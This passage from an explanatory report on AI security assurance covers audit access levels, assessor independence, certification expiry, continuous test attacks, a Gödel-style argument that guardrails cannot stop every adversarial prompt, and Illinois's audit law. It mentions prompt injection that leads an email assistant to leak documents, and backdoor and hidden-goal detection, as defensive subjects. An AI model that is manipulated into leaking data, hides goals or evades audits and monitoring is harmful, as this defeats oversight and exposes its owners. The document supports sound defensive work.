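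In the table, a framework has an acceptance criterion only if it defines what counts as a pass, rather than leaving that to the vendor or operator.

| Framework and status | Layers covered | Requirements | Test method | Acceptance criterion | Verdict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, in force | Data, model, software, suppliers, access controls | Yes | No; companion in development in January 2026 | No; operators use their own risk tolerance | No |
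| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282, draft | AI-specific assets and attacks, without conventional infrastructure | Yes | Families of tests | Has a short subclause, probably without thresholds | Left to assessment under the AI Act |
| ICCC protection profile, proposal | AI-specific assets, within the chosen product boundary | Yes | Vulnerability analysis and penetration tests | Attack potential | Every requirement must pass |
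| ISO/IEC 27090, draft in May 2026 | AI-specific threats | Guidance only | No | No | No |
| NIST overlays, proposed in August 2025 | AI use and development, with general security controls | Yes | Existing procedures for general controls | No; left to the agency | An official accepts or rejects the risk |
| OWASP verification standard, in development in 2025 | Data, model and application | Yes | Verifiable statements | Clear for simple functions, open for resistance to attack | Three levels |
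| AIC4, published in 2021 | AI cloud service | Yes | Audit of controls and of the provider's tests | Partly left to the provider | Auditor's opinion |
| GB/T 42888-2023, in force | Algorithms and services that use them | Yes | Yes | Assessor judges each requirement | Has an assessment process |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, one trial | Data, model and application | Threat list | Attack prompts and testing tools | No | Four risk grades, none defined as a pass |
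| Huang and colleagues, five projects | Software, suppliers, service and organisation | 62 controls | Inspection of evidence, no attacks | No | Fixed formula, without a pass mark |

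## How far a verdict can be trusted: assessors, access, repeatability and expiry

Even if a framework supplied tests, pass marks and a verdict rule, the email assistant's owner would still have to decide whether to believe the result. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, such as "no document leaves the company without approval". How much confidence is justified depends on what the assessor could examine, who chose and paid the assessor, whether a second assessor would have agreed, and whether the assistant has changed since the assessment.

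Buyers of certified products rarely learn how thoroughly the laboratory tested each requirement. According to Patel (2026), in *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, the laboratory knows this by the end of an evaluation, but the certificate shows only that the product is certified, and the full technical report stays confidential. Patel draws on experience as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claims about frequency, so the account is better evidence of how evaluations go wrong than of how often they do.

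### What different kinds of access can establish

An assessor who can only send requests to the assistant's model has much the same access as a customer. The assessor can find weaknesses by attacking the model, but can't confirm that customers use the version under test or find out who can copy the weights.

An assessor who has the weights can search for backdoors and test the model without its filter. In the hidden-goal experiment described earlier, only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. An assessor can use logs to check whether the developer ran its tests as described and whether it published only the favourable results.

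Some facts are available only inside the company. An assessor who interviews staff and reads records of internal decisions may find that managers skipped the release procedure, or that an unannounced model has wider permissions than the public one.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits of leading AI companies by depth, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

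| Level | Typical length | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
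| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights and training data, any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring or hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 the group considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. It thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Like the Common Criteria levels, these grades measure how well founded a conclusion is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's security is poor.

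Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a favourable finding about one system can mislead. A developer might protect its public service well but store its model weights on a poorly defended internal network. An audit of the public service alone could be accurate and still miss that more serious weakness. At least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

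The email assistant's owner probably could not afford such an audit or make a supplier accept one. The owner would have to rely on an audit shared by many customers and check that the audited configuration matched its own. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour, which they could use to check that the deployed model is the one they examined.

Deep access also creates a security risk, since an assessor who holds a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Assessors could instead work on the developer's premises or use computers that the developer monitors. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that uses trusted execution environments to protect both the developer's and the assessor's secrets. So far they have used the system only on small models that are not in production,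 and it would presumably share the weaknesses of its hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors follow the practice of financial auditors and draw an adverse conclusion if a developer refuses access without an adequate reason. Gekker and colleagues argue that trade secrets should not limit an assessment of a high-risk system. They suggest using assessors with security clearances and restricting who sees the most sensitive findings.

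Testers need even more help to imitate the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues report that no commercial red team can fully simulate such an attacker. They propose giving testers insider credentials, internal design information and the network access that an unknown software flaw might provide. The testers can then start from a position that a real attacker might take months to reach. A report on such a test should list this help so that readers don't assume an outsider could carry out the same break-in unaided.

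### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel explains that this matters most in vulnerability analysis, because no prescribed step guarantees that an evaluator will find an unknown flaw. How hard evaluators look depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and a laboratory that wants repeat business has little reason to look harder than the standard requires. In one case, researchers defeated a certified card payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line.

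The firm that reported the 0.00% attack success rate for Claude Code was working for Anthropic. There is no evidence that it held back, but a buyer who sees only the result can't tell whether the product is secure or the test was weak.

Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with the many AI security standards available. Specialists also disagree on what to test, and many AI-specific attacks lack reliable testing tools. The paper cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment.

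They propose several projects:

- Government red teams would attack leading AI companies using intelligence about real adversaries.
- Attackers and defenders would work together in some exercises, so that defenders could fix weaknesses as they learned of them.
- Auditors would follow standard procedures for sampling, interviews and technical tests, and would check how protections work in practice as well as how companies document them.
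- New tools would automate simpler checks, such as who has access to the weights.
- Rules on independence would separate auditing from consulting, rotate assessors and subject their work to outside review.

Brundage and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at each reactor site, as an example of continuous oversight. They would also require a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors, and create an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the payer might have its own interests. An insurer, for example, might care more about the losses it covers than about harm to outsiders.

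### How experts ranked the need for audits

Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on a workshop where 14 experts scored projects from 1 to 5 for importance, and converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of the scale. Each project's average therefore depends largely on how many experts gave it a 5. Assessment and auditing protocols averaged 36.83 and ranked seventh. The experts disagreed about these protocols somewhat more than usual. The standard deviation of their original scores was 1.10, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

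Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work. The group then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

Assessment protocols scored 1.74, second to a hub for security resources at 2.29. They are missing from the published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, as the group notes in an appendix. The formula is sensitive to work the researchers could not see. If they had counted no existing efforts but missed one confidential project, for example, the true score would be half the reported one.

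The authors also have a financial interest in the subject. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and hold equity. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. The authors disclose that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND arranged reviews by people without such interests, who read the disclosure first and looked for signs that the method favoured the authors' companies.

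This is a reason to give the authors' arguments more weight than the exact ranking, but it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Patel describes similar problems in a much older certification scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* warrants similar caution because its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or other products.

### Whether another assessor would agree

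The American Common Criteria scheme makes results easier to compare by evaluating all products in a category against the same protection profile, with prescribed tests. Patel explains that this works because the claims are lists. If a firewall is supposed to accept nine encryption methods, any laboratory can test each one. Nobody can list everything a trained model might do, so two laboratories testing the email assistant would have to choose their own attacks and could easily reach different verdicts.

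Laboratories might also interpret the same outcome differently. Patel notes that when a device correctly rejects a password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows that the connection closed but not why. Similarly, the assistant might fail to forward a document because it resisted the attack or because it could not find the file. Laboratories could reduce this ambiguity by first checking that the assistant can forward the document when an employee legitimately asks.

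There is little evidence on how often AI assessors agree. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, two assessors disagreed on 12 of 30 scores. In the hidden-goal experiment, the three successful teams reached the same finding, which is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one model. No study seems to have compared the verdicts of several independent laboratories on the same AI product.

Such a study could use a system with flaws that the organisers had planted and kept secret. Even equally skilled laboratories would sometimes disagree. If two laboratories each independently had a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, only one of them would find it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Both would miss it 9% of the time, so agreement alone would not show that they were right.

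### Whether certification goes with fewer vulnerabilities

The best evidence on whether Common Criteria evaluations predict security comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which collected records of 5,356 certificates and used software to match the products to known vulnerabilities. The researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

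They then compared each product's assurance level with the number and severity of vulnerabilities disclosed while its certificate was valid. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that higher levels always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

| Grade | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
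| Vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products evaluated at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others, but theirs tended to be less severe. This is consistent with deeper evaluation catching the worst flaws, but doesn't prove it. Vendors that seek high levels may already write better software, and popular products attract more researchers, who find more flaws.

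The study also compares certified products only with one another, so it can't show whether certification makes a product more secure. It leaves out smart cards, whose makers rarely use the public vulnerability register. The overall numbers are incomplete because the group could match only 684 certificates to products in the American vulnerability database. An unmatched product may have flaws that the method missed.

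No equivalent study seems to exist for AI, and one would be hard to carry out now because few AI products have certificates and the vulnerability register contains little about hosted models. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether AI assessments find real vulnerabilities and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Until somebody does this research, a good result is evidence about the tests the assessor performed, but nobody knows how well it predicts what attackers will achieve.

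### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

A verdict may also need an expiry date because no defence against prompts is permanent, as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes. The paper's mathematical proof, which NIST announced in June 2026, adapts the reasoning Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

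A policy is the operator's set of rules about which prompts are acceptable. Forbidden prompts are those that are unacceptable under the policy and blocked by it. A checker is a program, such as a guardrail, that examines a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of *T* that the checker can verify.

Vassilev assumes that an AI system's decisions are all computations and that prompts can have any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding a harmless sentence. The theorem is that for every checker *C* there is a true statement *T* such that

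*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every proof *p*.

The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a number *n*, and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, *T* must be true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt *x*, the program outputs *x* and stops.
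4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than *n* bits would have produced *x*, which contradicts *T*. It therefore never stops, so the checker can't verify *T* for any forbidden prompt, even though *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

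Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. In NIST's words, no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The five steps don't prove that conclusion. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to block the prompt. The search in step 3 even assumes that a program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. A guardrail that rejected every prompt would also be unable to verify *T*, but nothing would get past it. To show that attacks must succeed, the argument also needs the premise that a system which answers open-ended requests can't reliably separate harmful prompts from acceptable ones.

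Vassilev supports this premise informally by pointing to the ambiguity of language. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The results of the Gray Swan competition also support the premise, but they are good evidence about current systems rather than a mathematical proof about all possible ones.

A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test them all. The proof considers two cases. In one, *T* is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker fails to verify *T* because it isn't true, which reveals no weakness in the guardrail.

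### What the theorem leaves possible

Even if every set of guardrails has a gap, the theorem does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it. It applies equally to a model that an expert can break in ten minutes and to one that would take a large team ten years. Vassilev notes that the proof does not give attackers a method, and NIST describes the practical goal as making new attacks require more resources than attackers can spend. Expert-hours and attack potential scores are still useful because they estimate those resources.

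The theorem also doesn't rule out guarantees that come from restricting what a system can do. If the email assistant has no permission to send messages, and the code that enforces this is sound, no prompt can make it send one. The guarantee is narrow, because a hostile email might still lead the assistant to write a false summary that persuades an employee to send the document.

NIST reports that Vassilev recommends continuously searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is sensible advice for language models even if the theorem doesn't fully support its conclusion.

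### When a verdict should expire

Common Criteria evaluations are slow compared with the development of AI. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that they take six months to a year and cost about $250,000 on average. A provider could replace the model behind the email assistant several times in that period. When the paper was published, the United States kept certified products on the public list for two years and other countries for five.

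Even conventional products have this problem. Patel describes how, when a vendor releases a security patch, customers must choose between a patched version that isn't certified and a certified version with a known flaw. Certification schemes let vendors extend certificates to cover minor changes, but getting an extension often takes longer than attackers need to exploit a new flaw.

The extensions aren't always reassuring either. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 extensions that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability. In one case, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off. In another, the vendor fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three were public before then. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the scope of the evaluation, but their reasoning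 was in a confidential report.

Certain events, as well as a fixed expiry date, should therefore trigger a new assessment. How much work that assessment takes depends on which part of the verdict the event affects.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed weights | All results from attacks on the model | Attack tests and backdoor scan |
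| New standing instructions or filter settings | The attack success rate | Earlier attacks, plus new ones adapted to the change |
| New tool or wider permissions | Which harms an attacker can cause | Threat analysis and tests through the new tool |
| Firmware or driver update | Hardware results and any verdict that relies on them | Fingerprint check and review of the change |
| New attack technique or more capable attacking AI | Estimates of the effort an attack takes | Attack potential scores, even if the product is unchanged |
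| Successful attack in real use | The claim that the attack violated | Investigation of the cause and tests of similar attacks |

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. They also warn auditors against overreacting, since a certificate would be useless if it lapsed whenever someone corrected a typing error in the assistant's instructions.

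If vendors alone decided which changes were minor, they would have an incentive to call most changes minor. A better rule might let a vendor make agreed types of change without prior approval if the assistant passed a stated set of tests after each one. The vendor would also have to publish its reasons for treating a change as minor, which would avoid the secrecy that Janovsky and colleagues encountered.

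### Continuous testing beside a dated certificate

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the parts of a company that change faster more often. Auditors might examine management and security procedures once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use software to monitor the behaviour and settings of live systems continuously.

For the email assistant, monitoring could begin by comparing fingerprints. Patel recommends that certified products have a command that reports whether they are in the evaluated configuration. A hosted service could report its signed fingerprints in the same way. The assessor would then know from any mismatch that the verdict might no longer apply, even if the provider had not announced a change.

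Regular test attacks could then detect changes in behaviour. Suppose the certificate records a leak rate of 0.2%, and a program sends the assistant 300 test attacks a day and raises an alarm if four or more succeed. If the attempts are independent and the rate stays the same, a false alarm will occur about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 2%, the alarm has an 85% chance of going off on the first day. A smaller increase would take longer to detect.

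A fixed set of attacks soon becomes a poor test, so the testers would need to keep some attacks secret, replace them regularly and have specialists search for new ones. Gekker and colleagues likewise propose continuous testing to complement periodic audits by outsiders.

A dated certificate would still be useful for parts that change slowly. For software that changes constantly, Patel considers two options. An assessor could certify the process that produces new versions and examine samples, or certify a stable core and allow the rest to change. There is no workable scheme for either yet, and under both a certificate would mean less than it does now.

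The second option suits the email assistant fairly well. The code that requires approval before a document leaves could be the certified core, and its certificate would stay valid until that code or its permissions change. The model would have a published attack success rate with a recent date. If the model became easier to manipulate, the owner would know to restrict its use, and the approval rule would still stop it from sending documents on its own.

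### Laws that require audits

Illinois is creating the clearest legal demand for AI audits in the United States. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's new law requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must check the developer's compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the scope slightly more narrowly, as compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework.

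DLA Piper (2026) reports that the law also requires auditors to be independent, have appropriate experience and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and that they must receive all the materials they need. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that auditors must look for material gaps and that summaries of their findings become public. It notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such a recurring audit.

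The audits cover security only in part. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists the security of model weights among the subjects that a developer's framework must address, along with catastrophic risks and the internal use of AI. An auditor would therefore have reason to check whether the developer protects its weights as promised. But the developer writes the framework, and the check reveals less about the weights' security if the framework's requirements are weak. The email assistant's leak of an ordinary business document would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass its audit and still supply a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

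An annual audit may also come too late to cover a new model. Skadden says developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, and the report must describe how any outside evaluators were involved. Customers may therefore have to rely on the developer's own account until the next audit.

As of July 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American AI law besides Illinois's that required an outside audit. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and supervise organisations that audit the largest developers. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would be feasible. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those required by the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children, but those two laws concern online content rather than the security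 of AI models.

Companies are also starting to offer assessments that no law requires. In October, Singal (2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*) reported that the British standards body BSI had introduced schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of language models and product risk management. A buyer interested in security would have to check whether a scheme includes test attacks on the product.
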